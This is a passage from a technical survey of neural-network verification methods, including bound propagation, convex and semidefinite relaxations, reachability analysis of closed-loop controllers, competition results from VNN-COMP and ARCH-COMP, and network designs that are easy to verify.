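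A bound is also more useful than proof that one target is unreachable, because knowing that x' is at most 1 rules out every target above 1. For the LiDAR robot, bounds on the next position would exclude most target regions, so a verifier could do one calculation per starting region and query only the few remaining pairs separately. With 142,487 regions, that would avoid separate queries for most of the 20 billion pairs.

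### Bounds without a linear programming solver

Solving a linear program for every branch is slow on a large network. Bound propagation uses substitution instead of a solver. It works backwards from the output, replacing each neuron's output with a linear function that lies above or below it, until only the network's input remains.

To bound x' from above, h2 needs an upper line and h1, which has a negative coefficient, needs a lower line. The upper line is the triangle's, h2 ≤ x/3. For the lower line there is a choice, because h1 ≥ α(x − 1) holds for every α between 0 and 1. Substituting both lines gives

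x' ≤ (5/3 − 2α)x + 2α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value is either 2α, at x = 0, or 5 − 4α, at x = 3. With α = 0 the bound is 5, and with α = 1 it is 2. The best choice is α = 5/6, which gives 5/3, the same value as the linear program.

The two values agree because of linear programming duality. Every linear program has a dual problem, and each feasible solution of the dual gives a valid bound on the original. The best dual solution gives the exact optimum. Choosing α amounts to choosing a dual solution, so even a poor choice gives a valid, though loose, bound. A verifier can therefore stop improving α at any time and still have a sound result.

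α,β-CROWN, the tool that came first in the 2025 verification competition, is built on this idea. It improves the α values by gradient ascent, using the same kind of software and hardware as neural network training. It optimises the bounds on hidden neurons together with those on the output.

The β in its name refers to the splits. Plain bound propagation ignores a constraint such as x ≤ 1 from the inactive branch and still allows x to be anything from 0 to 3. But 1 − x is never negative in this branch, so adding β(1 − x) to an expression, with β ≥ 0, cannot make it smaller. The result is still an upper bound. For the input of neuron 2, this gives

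x − 2 ≤ x − 2 + β(1 − x).

With β = 1 the right-hand side is −1 for every x, so neuron 2 is inactive. The bound on the next state is then x' ≤ x + β(1 − x). With β = 0 this allows x' to reach 3, but with β = 1 it gives x' ≤ 1, as the linear program did. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves in general that every β ≥ 0 gives a valid bound, and uses this to handle splits without a linear programming solver.

Each calculation is mostly a series of matrix multiplications, and the branches do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process thousands of them at once. The simplex method is much harder to parallelize on a GPU because each pivot depends on the previous one. Even if the α and β values are not quite optimal and the verifier needs more splits, it can still finish sooner because each branch takes less time.

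According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the tool can also handle transformers and functions such as sine and cosine, and on smaller networks it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver. In 2025 its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which tightens the bounds on hidden neurons during the search and removes parts of a branch that cannot contain a counterexample.

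### The limit of treating neurons one at a time

In the running example, no choice of α gives a bound below 5/3. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains one neuron's graph, so no method that relaxes each neuron separately to a convex set can give a tighter bound than the linear program over the triangles. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit applies to a large class of verifiers. They put existing linear relaxation methods, including the dual ones, into a single framework and solved its best relaxation exactly.

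Their experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs took more than 22 CPU-years. They compared the changes to an image that a verifier could prove harmless with the changes that a gradient-based attack could exploit. Solving the relaxation exactly did little to close the gap between the two. Some of the gap could be due to attacks missing counterexamples, but better tuning of the same relaxation evidently would not remove it.

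The barrier applies to a relaxation used without case splits. Branch and bound overcomes it by splitting, but may create exponentially many branches. The alternative is a tighter relaxation that needs fewer splits.

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that holds for every true behaviour of the network but excludes some of the false ones that the relaxation allows. In the running example, h2 ≤ h1/2 is such an inequality. Below x = 2 its left side is 0, and from x = 2 to x = 3 it says that x − 2 ≤ (x − 1)/2, which is true up to x = 3. With this cut,

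x' = x − 2h1 + 2h2 ≤ x − h1 ≤ 1,

where the last step uses h1 ≥ x − 1. A single cut thus proves the system safe without any split. It also implies the clause "a, or not b" that SMC learned in its fourth round, because h2 must be 0 whenever h1 is 0. But the cut limits how large h2 can be when both neurons are active, which a clause about phases cannot do.

Good cuts are hard to find. A network has an enormous number of valid inequalities, but most don't improve the bound, and each one the verifier adds slows every later calculation. α,β-CROWN can include cuts in its bound propagation, and it infers some of them from branches it has already refuted.

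Cuts can also come from a single neuron. The triangle treats h as a function of t alone, although t is a weighted sum of many inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) derives stronger inequalities by considering those inputs separately. A fast propagation method that uses these inequalities outperformed the best possible method based on triangles. The inequalities would not help in the running example, where each neuron has only one input.

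Semidefinite relaxations capture relationships between pairs of neurons. A ReLU with input t and output h satisfies h ≥ 0, h ≥ t and h(h − t) = 0. The equation contains products of variables, which a linear program cannot handle. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues. This condition is convex, but the matrix's number of entries grows with the square of the number of neurons. For a network with 1,536 ReLUs, a single matrix for the whole network has more than a million distinct entries.

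The standard semidefinite relaxation can still leave a large gap. *$(\text{DNN})^2$* (Rosen, 2026) tightens it by also requiring the entries of the matrix to be non-negative. At practical sizes, the resulting program is too large for interior-point methods, the usual solvers for semidefinite programs, so Rosen represents the matrix as a product of smaller factors. This saves memory but makes the problem non-convex, so Rosen then searches for a certificate that the solution is a global optimum. The bounds were consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite ones and often exact. The method is intended for verifying neural network controllers and perception systems, but it has not yet been shown to compete with bound propagation on speed.

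### PEREGRiNN, from the group behind SMC

In *PEREGRiNN*, Shoukry's group moved from SMC to branch and bound (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020). They kept the convex solver and the use of slacks to guide the search, but dropped the SAT solver and the learned clauses. The search fixes one neuron at a time, starting with the layers closest to the input, instead of proposing a complete activation pattern. If the convex program for a partial pattern has no solution, the search backtracks and tries the other phase of a neuron it has already fixed.

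For a neuron whose phase is still open, the convex program contains only h ≥ 0 and h ≥ t, the two lower sides of the triangle. Fixing the phase replaces these with exact constraints. Before solving the program, PEREGRiNN passes bounds through the network using symbolic interval analysis, which tracks how each neuron depends on the input. If the bounds show that a neuron is stable, PEREGRiNN fixes its phase without further computation. At the start, PEREGRiNN also runs the network on random inputs, in case a counterexample is easy to find.

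In PEREGRiNN, Khedr and colleagues gave the convex program an objective, whereas other verifiers of the time used it only to check whether a partial pattern was feasible. Each neuron has a slack s = h − t, and the solver minimises the weighted sum of the slacks. Minimising such a sum tends to make many of its terms exactly zero. A neuron with zero slack has h = t and is working correctly in its active phase, so the solution should leave few neurons in an impossible state. PEREGRiNN then fixes the neuron with the largest slack among those still in an impossible state in the earliest unfinished layer.

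In the running example, the smallest total slack that reaches the target of 1.5 is 0.25, at x = 3, with h1 = 2 and h2 = 1.25. Neuron 1 has no slack because its input is also 2. Neuron 2 has an input of 1, so it has all the slack, and PEREGRiNN would split on it. This is the better split because both branches are infeasible and the proof is finished after three convex programs. If PEREGRiNN had split on neuron 1 instead, the inactive branch would have put no upper limit on h2, and the convex program alone could not have refuted that branch.

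The weights come from SMC's path-planning technique, which delays the first violation as long as possible. PEREGRiNN uses them for the opposite purpose, to push the slack into the earliest layer that still has open neurons, because it will make the next split there.

The penalty is an imperfect measure of error. A neuron with an input of −5 and an output of 0 behaves correctly but has a slack of 5, so minimizing the penalty steers the solver away from inactive neurons. The cost function that Wu and colleagues later added to Marabou does not have this problem.

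Khedr and colleagues tested each feature by replacing one at a time. Their 200 test cases were questions about whether small changes to an image of a digit could alter a network's answer. With time limits above about 1.2 seconds, the verifier proved considerably more cases with equal weights on the slacks than with no objective, and more still with the layer-dependent weights. Reversing the weights made the results worse. Choosing the neuron with the largest slack worked better than choosing one at random or the one with the smallest slack. The full version settled nearly 130 cases with fewer than 25 calls to the convex solver.

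The PEREGRiNN paper also compares the tool with four other verifiers on 300 questions about networks with 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLUs. Each tool ran on a single processor core. PEREGRiNN proved 206 cases, nnenum 172, Venus 159, Neurify 149 and Marabou 125. Neurify was the fastest on easy cases but made little further progress, while PEREGRiNN gained most from longer time limits. The paper gives the time limit as 300 seconds, but its raw data include a PEREGRiNN result that took 467 seconds and show other runs stopping at 600 seconds.

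These networks are far larger than the ones Sun and colleagues could handle with SMC. The comparison isn't direct, because Sun and colleagues listed every possible pattern, while PEREGRiNN only has to solve one verification problem. But PEREGRiNN accepts convex constraints linking the network's input to its output, so Khedr could later use it instead of SMC to check the robot's moves.

### The verification competition

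The yearly VNN-COMP competition gives a broader comparison. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the Lisbon round. The organisers again ran all the tools on Amazon's cloud computers and used common file formats for networks and properties. The following results are from 2025.

Each team in 2025 chose one of several cloud machines of equal cost. The main choices were a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and one with 32 virtual processors and an Nvidia A10G GPU with 24 GB of memory. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The main track had 2,699 questions across 16 benchmarks, so the maximum score was 1,600.

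| Tool | Main technique | Machine | Questions solved | Wrong or unconfirmed answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation, branch and bound | GPU | 2,575 | 0 | 1,600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | branch and bound with conflict clauses | GPU | 2,425 | 17 | 1,360.1 |
| PyRAT | reachable sets, branch and bound | CPU | 2,090 | 2 | 1,218.5 |
| CORA | reachable sets with splitting | GPU | 1,854 | 20 | 954.6 |
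| nnenum | reachable sets with refinement | CPU | 1,596 | 0 | 740.8 |
| NNV | reachable sets, some statistical checks | GPU | 1,082 | 19 | 697.3 |
| SobolBox | sampling | CPU | 1,057 | 437 | 529.0 |

In these scores, a counterexample counts if it violates the property to within a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding errors can make the same input give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Without the tolerance, NNV came first on the CIFAR-100 image benchmark with 190 claimed proofs out of 200, but 19 of them counted as wrong once the tolerance was applied. The first four places overall were the same under both rules.

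α,β-CROWN had the top score on every benchmark in the main track, sometimes jointly with other tools. The organisers observed that the best tools seem to be converging on bound propagation on GPUs within branch and bound. This strongly supports the emphasis on bounds, though NeuralSAT's second place means that the competition does not show conflict clauses to be useless.

One benchmark tests the two approaches on a problem that should favour logic. It encodes random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, much as in the proof that verification is NP-hard. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 questions. Formulas of this size are also easy for an ordinary SAT solver, so the result doesn't show that bounds can replace SAT solving on hard logical problems.

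### Controllers and image classifiers

The benchmarks differ greatly in the number of inputs that can vary. The next table covers the control benchmarks and most of the image classification benchmarks. An asterisk marks a benchmark from the competition's extended track, which fewer teams entered.

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Control** | | | | |
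| ACAS Xu | advise an aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| LinearizeNN | steer a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| cersyve | certify the safety of a controlled system | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU* | certify the stability of a quadrotor | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| **Images** | | | | |
| MetaRoom | recognise indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 |
| TinyImageNet | classify photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 175 of 200 |
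| CORA | classify digits and photographs | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | classify photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| ViT* | classify photographs with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| VGGNet16* | classify photographs | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The rest include malware detection, database lookup and predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. All 124 questions that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in the main track were about image classifiers. It solved every question about control in both tracks.

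The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGGNet16, has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer in the ViT benchmark, yet α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGGNet16 questions. Some of those questions allow changes to only a few pixels, which leaves most of the neurons stable. Success rates on the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks understate how often a verifier would succeed on a random image, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these benchmarks, removed cases that simple bound propagation could verify.

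In 2025, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, including those on which Reluplex had timed out in 2017. One of the three, nnenum, ran without a GPU, so verifying networks of this size doesn't require special hardware.

These results concern single questions about a network, and the competition's format makes it awkward to include the system's dynamics. To check a relationship between inputs and outputs, LinearizeNN needs extra connections that carry the inputs through to the output. The cersyve benchmark also builds the dynamics and controller into the network, so that a standard verifier can check conditions that guarantee safety at every later step. Six of its 12 questions required a proof and six a counterexample. α,β-CROWN solved all 12, NeuralSAT 10 and PyRAT 8. NeuralSAT and PyRAT found all six counterexamples but missed some of the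 proofs.

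## Over-approximating the reachable states

The solvers described so far give exact answers, usually about a network alone or about one step of the loop. Reachability analysis instead starts from a set of initial states, computes the set of states the system can be in after one step, uses that set to compute the next, and so on. The system is safe for N steps if none of these sets touches the unsafe region.

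Computing the reachable sets exactly is rarely practical. With a ReLU network and linear physics, the set reachable after one step can have a separate piece for every activation pattern that occurs among the initial states, and each piece can split again at the next step. If the physics follows nonlinear differential equations, there is usually no formula for the exact set. Most tools therefore compute a larger set with a simpler shape that is certain to contain the true one. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses such sets to prove that a system avoids an unsafe region, which holds if the larger set does not overlap that region, and that it is in a goal region at a given time, which holds if the larger set for that time lies inside the goal.

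An over-approximation can be good enough because a well-designed system usually has room to spare. If a car never comes closer than 20 metres to the one ahead, a reachable set that is several metres too large is still enough to prove that they don't collide. The computation also grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as long as the description of the set stays the same size. But the excess can grow with each step until the set reaches the unsafe region.

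### How the error grows

In the running example, states of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The table compares the true reachable set with two over-approximations. One adds the controller's output range to the range of x, and the other uses the triangle relaxation.

| Step | True set | Separate ranges | Triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −2 to 3 | −2/3 to 5/3 |
| 2 | 0 to 1 | −4 to 3 | −2/3 to 1 |
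| 3 | 0 to 1 | −6 to 3 | −2/3 to 1 |

The real system stops moving after one step. With separate ranges, the set grows by 2 at every step, because the calculation allows the controller to output −2 at states where it outputs 0. With triangles, the error stops growing, but the set still touches the unsafe region at step 1. Cutting the initial set in half at x = 1.5 removes this error, because the triangles then give exactly 0 to 1 for each half.

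Whether errors die out depends on the loop as well as the relaxation. Suppose each step adds an error e to the set's half-width, and the loop multiplies the distance between two nearby states by a. After N steps the total error is

e(1 + a + a² + … + a^(N−1)).

If a is 0.5, the total never exceeds 2e. If a is 1, the total is N times e. If a is 1.1, it reaches about 1,160e after 50 steps. In practice e also increases as the set grows, because more neurons can be in either phase and their triangles are larger. This feedback can make a computed set grow rapidly even when every simulated trajectory settles down.

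Another error comes from the shape a tool uses to store the set. Suppose the physics rotates a square by 45 degrees at each step, and the tool then encloses the result in an upright box. Every step makes the box √2 times as wide. After eight steps the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope avoids this last error. It consists of all points c + ξ1 g1 + … + ξk gk, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors called generators, and each coefficient ξ ranges from −1 to 1. To apply a linear map, the tool multiplies the centre and the generators by the map's matrix, and the result is exact.

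The coefficients also preserve the link between the state and the control input. In the running example, if x is between 1 and 2, then x = 1.5 + 0.5ξ and the controller outputs 2 − 2x = −1 − ξ. Adding the two gives x' = 0.5 − 0.5ξ, whose range is exactly 0 to 1. Adding the ranges of x and the control input separately would give −1 to 2.

Zonotopes lose precision at neurons that can be either active or inactive. The ReLU's graph has a bend, so the tool encloses it in a parallelogram and adds a generator for the uncertainty. If the neuron's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the parallelogram has area −lu, twice that of the triangle relaxation.

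NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, mainly uses star sets. A star has the same form as a zonotope, but its coefficients can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities instead of only being bounded between −1 and 1, so it can represent the triangle exactly. But finding the range of a neuron may require solving a linear program. NNV also has an exact mode, which splits a star in two wherever a neuron can change phase, so the number of stars can grow exponentially.

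*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested these options on the two ACAS Xu properties that forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead. The table shows how many networks each method proved safe. Three of the 45 networks violate both properties.

| Method | First version: proved | Seconds | Second version: proved | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
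| Approximate stars | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
| Exact stars | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| Reluplex | 42 | 28,454 | 42 | 11,880 |

These questions concern only the network, but they show how much precision depends on the shape of the set. In closed loop, NNV can compute exact reachable sets only if the plant (the physical system under control) is linear and moves in discrete time steps. For nonlinear plants, it combines stars with zonotope methods from CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich.

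CORA now uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients can be multiplied together or raised to powers. These sets can be curved and non-convex, so they follow nonlinear motion more closely than flat-sided sets.

### Taylor models

A Taylor model describes a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. For example, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 to within 0.00026 when θ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Reachability tools use polynomials in the initial state and in time. To advance the system, a tool expands the solution of the differential equation up to a chosen order and chooses a trial interval for the remainder. It then substitutes the polynomial plus this interval into the equation and integrates. If the result lies within the polynomial plus the trial interval, so does the true solution.

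Because time is one of the variables, the set covers every moment between two control steps. This closes one of the gaps in Sun and colleagues' proof for the LiDAR robot, which covered the robot's position only at the time steps.

Ivanov and colleagues' tool Verisig converts the neural network into a hybrid system, meaning one that alternates between continuous motion and discrete switches. This is possible because the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) satisfies the differential equation dσ/dt = σ(1 − σ), so a sigmoid neuron's output can be treated as the end point of a continuous motion. An existing tool for hybrid systems can then analyse the network and the plant together. This method works for smooth activation functions but not for ReLU, which has a bend.

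POLAR, which Huang, Fan and colleagues published in 2022, handles ReLUs too. It replaces each activation function with a polynomial and an error interval, and passes the Taylor model through the network layer by layer. The control input is then a polynomial in the same variables as the state, which preserves the dependence between the two. JuliaReach, an open-source suite, uses Taylor models for the plant but zonotopes for the network, so it must convert between them at every control step.

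### Semidefinite programs that bound the next set

Hu and colleagues compute the next reachable set by solving a convex program. They describe this as the first reachability method based on convex optimisation for closed loops with neural-network controllers. Sun and colleagues had already applied a convex solver to a closed loop, but they used it to rule out moves between regions.

The method starts from the same quadratic ReLU constraints as other semidefinite relaxations. It adds one for every pair of neurons, which holds because a ReLU's slope between any two points is never below 0 or above 1:

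(h_j − h_i)² ≤ (h_j − h_i)(t_j − t_i).

The proof then combines three quadratic expressions. The first is non-negative for every state in the current set, and the second is non-negative for everything the network can do. The third is zero or negative exactly when the next state lies in a candidate set. The solver searches for multipliers that keep the sum of the three from being positive. In any real step the first two are at least zero, so the third can't be positive, and the next state must lie in the candidate set. Finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program, and the solver shrinks the candidate set as far as it can.

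Using a set with flat sides requires choosing the directions of the sides in advance and solving a separate program for each side. Hu and colleagues used eight sides over six steps for a system with two state variables and a network of 15 neurons, which amounts to 48 programs. For a quadrotor with six state variables, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 ReLUs, they used ellipsoids, which scale better with dimension. They verified that the quadrotor reaches a target region within ten steps, or one second, but the initial positions varied by only 5 centimetres either way along each axis.

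The matrix in the program has one row for every neuron, plus a few for the state and the control inputs, which gives 77 rows for the quadrotor. Each pair of neurons has a multiplier, so the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with 300 ReLUs, like those in ACAS Xu, would have 44,850 pairs. Hu and colleagues show with examples that the bounds can be tight, but they don't report running times.

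Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, replaced the semidefinite program with a linear one so that the analysis would scale better. They used the kind of linear upper and lower bounds that bound propagation provides, and recovered some precision by splitting the initial set.

### Keeping the binary variables

A hybrid zonotope has two kinds of coefficients. Some range continuously from −1 to 1, as in an ordinary zonotope, and the others must be exactly −1 or 1. Linear equations can link the coefficients. Each choice of the binary coefficients gives one convex piece, so a set with k binary coefficients can have up to 2^k pieces, which the tool doesn't have to list.

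A set description with binary coefficients can exactly represent a ReLU whose input is bounded, because the ReLU's graph consists of two line segments and one binary coefficient selects between them. If the physics is linear, the reachable set of the closed loop is therefore also exact. Each step adds at most one binary coefficient per neuron, so the description grows in proportion to the number of steps, while a list of separate stars can grow exponentially.

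Checking whether the set touches the unsafe region is harder, because it requires solving a mixed-integer program. For a controller with 300 ReLUs, the set could have 3,000 binary coefficients after ten steps, as many as encoding all ten steps at once would need. The user can make the check easier but less exact by letting some of these coefficients vary continuously, which enlarges the set. Letting all of them vary continuously gives a single convex set.

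Hybrid zonotopes can also enclose nonlinear dynamics. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) breaks a complicated function into simpler ones that are easier to enclose. The resulting set is an over-approximation, but it can still be non-convex.

### The ARCH-COMP results

ARCH-COMP is a yearly comparison of tools for verifying physical systems, with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which tested four tools on 12 benchmarks using the same server. The tools were CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach (which combines the bound propagation of α,β-CROWN with Taylor models) and immrax (which uses intervals and polytopes).

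The next table gives the times in seconds for most of the 2026 tasks. "Unknown" means the tool could not prove the property for the full initial set, and a dash marks a missing result or size.

| Task | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Horizon (control steps) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s (50) | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
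| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 4 | 3 layers | 20 s (20) | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s (50) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s (30) | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | – | 1 s (20) | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | – | 1 s (20) | unknown | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s (50) | 33 | 3,466 | unknown |
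| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 412 | 135 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s (30) | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s (40) | unknown | – | unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | – | 10 s (500) | unknown | unknown | – |

All three tools also found violations for an airplane with 12 state variables and for the "more robust" controller of the double pendulum, each within seven seconds.

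The tools rank differently on closed-loop systems than on networks alone. In the 2025 verification competition for networks alone, α,β-CROWN solved far more problems than CORA. In closed loop, CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor, but CROWN-Reach proved the double pendulum safe and CORA could not. How a tool represents the plant's motion evidently matters as much as how well it bounds the network. Neither Verisig nor POLAR took part in 2025 or 2026, so they cannot be compared using these results.

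No tool solved the docking task or the full version of the pole-balancing task. In the docking task, a spacecraft must keep its speed below a limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failures to this nonlinear limit, but the choice of initial states probably matters too. In the worst corner of the initial set, the speed is 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so an error of less than 2 per cent is enough to break the proof. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of initial velocities, their tool verified the task in about seven seconds.

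The pole-balancing controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the error can build up over 500 steps. The pole must then stay within a thousandth of its target. CORA succeeded only after its team shrank the initial set to 40 per cent of its original width in each dimension, or about 2.6 per cent of its volume.

A benchmark based on a relative of ACAS Xu tests vertical collision-avoidance advice over ten steps. The property should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose. The tools instead assumed that the pilot follows a fixed rule, either always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder. Under the second rule, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety for one of four initial climb rates and found violations for the other three. Those proofs don't cover a pilot who switches between accelerations.

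Some verdicts also depend on how a tool models the controller. Most tools hold the control input constant between samples, while immrax models the network as reacting continuously. The single pendulum violates its specification under continuous control, although the other three tools verified it with sampled control. Sasaki and colleagues' results table lists an immrax violation for the rigid body, but the accompanying text describes the property as verified.

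Progress on these benchmarks has been slow. In 2025, five tools attempted the same 12, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) records only one more verified instance than in 2024. In 2026 the returning tools' results were essentially unchanged, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 after a software overhaul. NNV took part in 2025 but not in 2026. It verified the distance-keeping car in 27 seconds, compared with 3 for CORA, and its team attributed its unsolved tasks to the conservativeness of the approach.

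The controllers are also small. Sasaki and colleagues note that none has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and they call for larger networks and richer physics.

### Splitting, counterexamples and nonlinear motion

Many of the successful proofs relied on cutting the initial set into pieces. CROWN-Reach used 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor and 640 for the navigation controller with standard training. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that in 2025 NNV needed 1,400 pieces for the single pendulum, which has only two state variables. The pieces are independent, so a tool can process them in parallel, but cutting each of n dimensions into k parts gives k^n pieces. JuliaReach could verify the quadrotor only for an initial set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, and covering the original set would take 10^12 boxes of that size.

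A computed set that touches the unsafe region doesn't give a counterexample, because the set may be too large and the point of contact may not lie on any real trajectory. An SMC solver, by contrast, returns a specific state whenever its formula has a solution. Reachability tools search for violations separately, usually by simulation. NNV tries 1,000 random starting points and answers "unknown" if all of them are safe. CORA simulates first, and if it finds a violation, it recomputes that run with sets to make sure that numerical errors didn't cause it.

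The strongest reason to accept these drawbacks is that over-approximation can handle nonlinear dynamics. SMC accepts only affine equations, which rules out sines and cosines. One could enclose each curve between straight pieces, but every piece adds another choice for the SAT solver. Ten of the 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks have nonlinear dynamics, which tools based on Taylor models or polynomial zonotopes handle directly.

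Simplifying the physics instead can change the verification result. Tran and colleagues analysed a network that controls a car's distance from the one ahead, in a scenario where the leading car brakes hard. Using the linear model of the cars on which the network had been trained, NNV took under ten seconds to prove the system safe for leading-car starting speeds of 29 to 30 metres per second. When they added a small drag term proportional to the square of the speed, NNV found the system unsafe at every initial speed they tested.

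## Networks designed to be easy to verify

Simplifying the physics can give a wrong answer about the real machine, but engineers are free to design the controller. The group that developed SMC argues that engineers should use this freedom to choose a network whose structure makes proofs fast. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021) point out in *Fast BATLLNN* that proving a closed loop safe can take many calls to a network verifier, so each call has to be quick. Khedr and Shoukry (2023) describe their approach in *DeepBern-Nets* as moving computation from verification to training.

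### Two-level lattice networks

A ReLU network computes a function made of affine pieces, but its weights don't list the pieces. To find one, a solver has to fix the phases. A two-level lattice network stores the pieces directly. Its first layer computes N affine functions ℓ_1 to ℓ_N. The remaining layers take the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, then the maximum of the M results:

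f(x) = max over groups j of (min over i in group j of ℓ_i(x)).

This form can represent any continuous function with finitely many affine pieces, which includes the function of every ReLU network. In the running example, the next state is

x' = max( min(x, 2 − x), x − 2 ).

A maximum reaches a target if any of its entries does, whereas a minimum requires all of its entries to reach it. So x' can reach 1.5 only if x and 2 − x are both at least 1.5, which is impossible, or if x − 2 is at least 1.5, which requires x to be at least 3.5. Two small linear problems prove the system safe without involving phases. In general, verifying an upper limit on the output takes one feasibility check per group, plus at most N more linear programs per group for boundary cases.

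Lower limits are harder. The output falls below a value a only if every group contains a function below a. Picking one function from each group gives up to 2^M combinations even when the groups have only two members. Ferlez and colleagues avoid this list by using geometry. Each equation ℓ_i(x) = a defines a hyperplane, and N hyperplanes cut a space of n dimensions into at most

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n)

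regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. Within a region, the same functions are below a throughout, so one test per region is enough. (The pseudocode in the paper prints a different test, which would wrongly conclude that x' in the running example never falls below 0.5. This is probably a misprint.)

For a fixed number of inputs n, the number of regions grows like N^n/n!, which is polynomial in N. This doesn't conflict with NP-hardness, because n is not fixed in the 3-SAT construction. But the exponent matters in practice, since with N = 64 the maximum number of regions is 2,081 for two inputs, 8.3 million for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and about 2 × 10^14 for 15 inputs.

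*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) had already given polynomial-time algorithms for lattice networks and shallow networks. Fast BATLLNN accepts only separate limits on each output, which lets it roughly halve the exponent in the running time, from 2n to n.

Ferlez and colleagues tested Fast BATLLNN on 240 synthetic lattice networks with two inputs and between 256 and 16,384 neurons. With four processor cores, it settled all 240 questions in 17 seconds. With a limit of 300 seconds per question, nnenum settled 193, PEREGRiNN 186 and α,β-CROWN 153. The comparison favours Fast BATLLNN because most of the other tools could not read the lattice structure, so the team had to give them a flattened version in which neurons receive many unnecessary inputs.

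Fast BATLLNN also handled random networks with up to 30 inputs and N = 64 without a timeout. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their generator stopped producing harder networks as the number of inputs grew. With 15 inputs, timeouts became more common as they increased N towards 512.

The lattice form can express everything a ReLU network can, but it may need far more neurons because it stores each distinct affine piece, whereas a deep network reuses its neurons across many pieces. For the widest LiDAR controller, an equivalent lattice network might need one affine function for each of the 1,722 patterns in a single region of the floor. Ferlez and colleagues suggest designing controllers in lattice form from the start, and did not study conversion. The specialisation also limits the tool's use. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*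 (2023), it could compete on only one benchmark, which consists of lattice networks.

### Polynomials that carry their own bounds

DeepBern-Nets replace the ReLU with a polynomial whose shape the network learns in training. They write it in Bernstein form, which for degree 2 on the interval from 0 to 1 is

q(z) = c0 (1 − z)² + 2 c1 z(1 − z) + c2 z².

The three factors (1 − z)², 2z(1 − z) and z² are never negative on this interval, and they add up to 1. So q(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients c0, c1 and c2 and lies between the smallest and largest of them.

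On [0, 1], the polynomial q(z) = z² − z has Bernstein coefficients 0, −½ and 0, so its values lie between −½ and 0. Its true range is −¼ to 0. Interval arithmetic would bound z² and −z separately and give −1 to 1. Cutting the interval in half makes the Bernstein bound exact. Repeated averaging of neighbouring coefficients gives 0, −¼, −¼ for the left half and −¼, −¼, 0 for the right half, and both lists give the range −¼ to 0.

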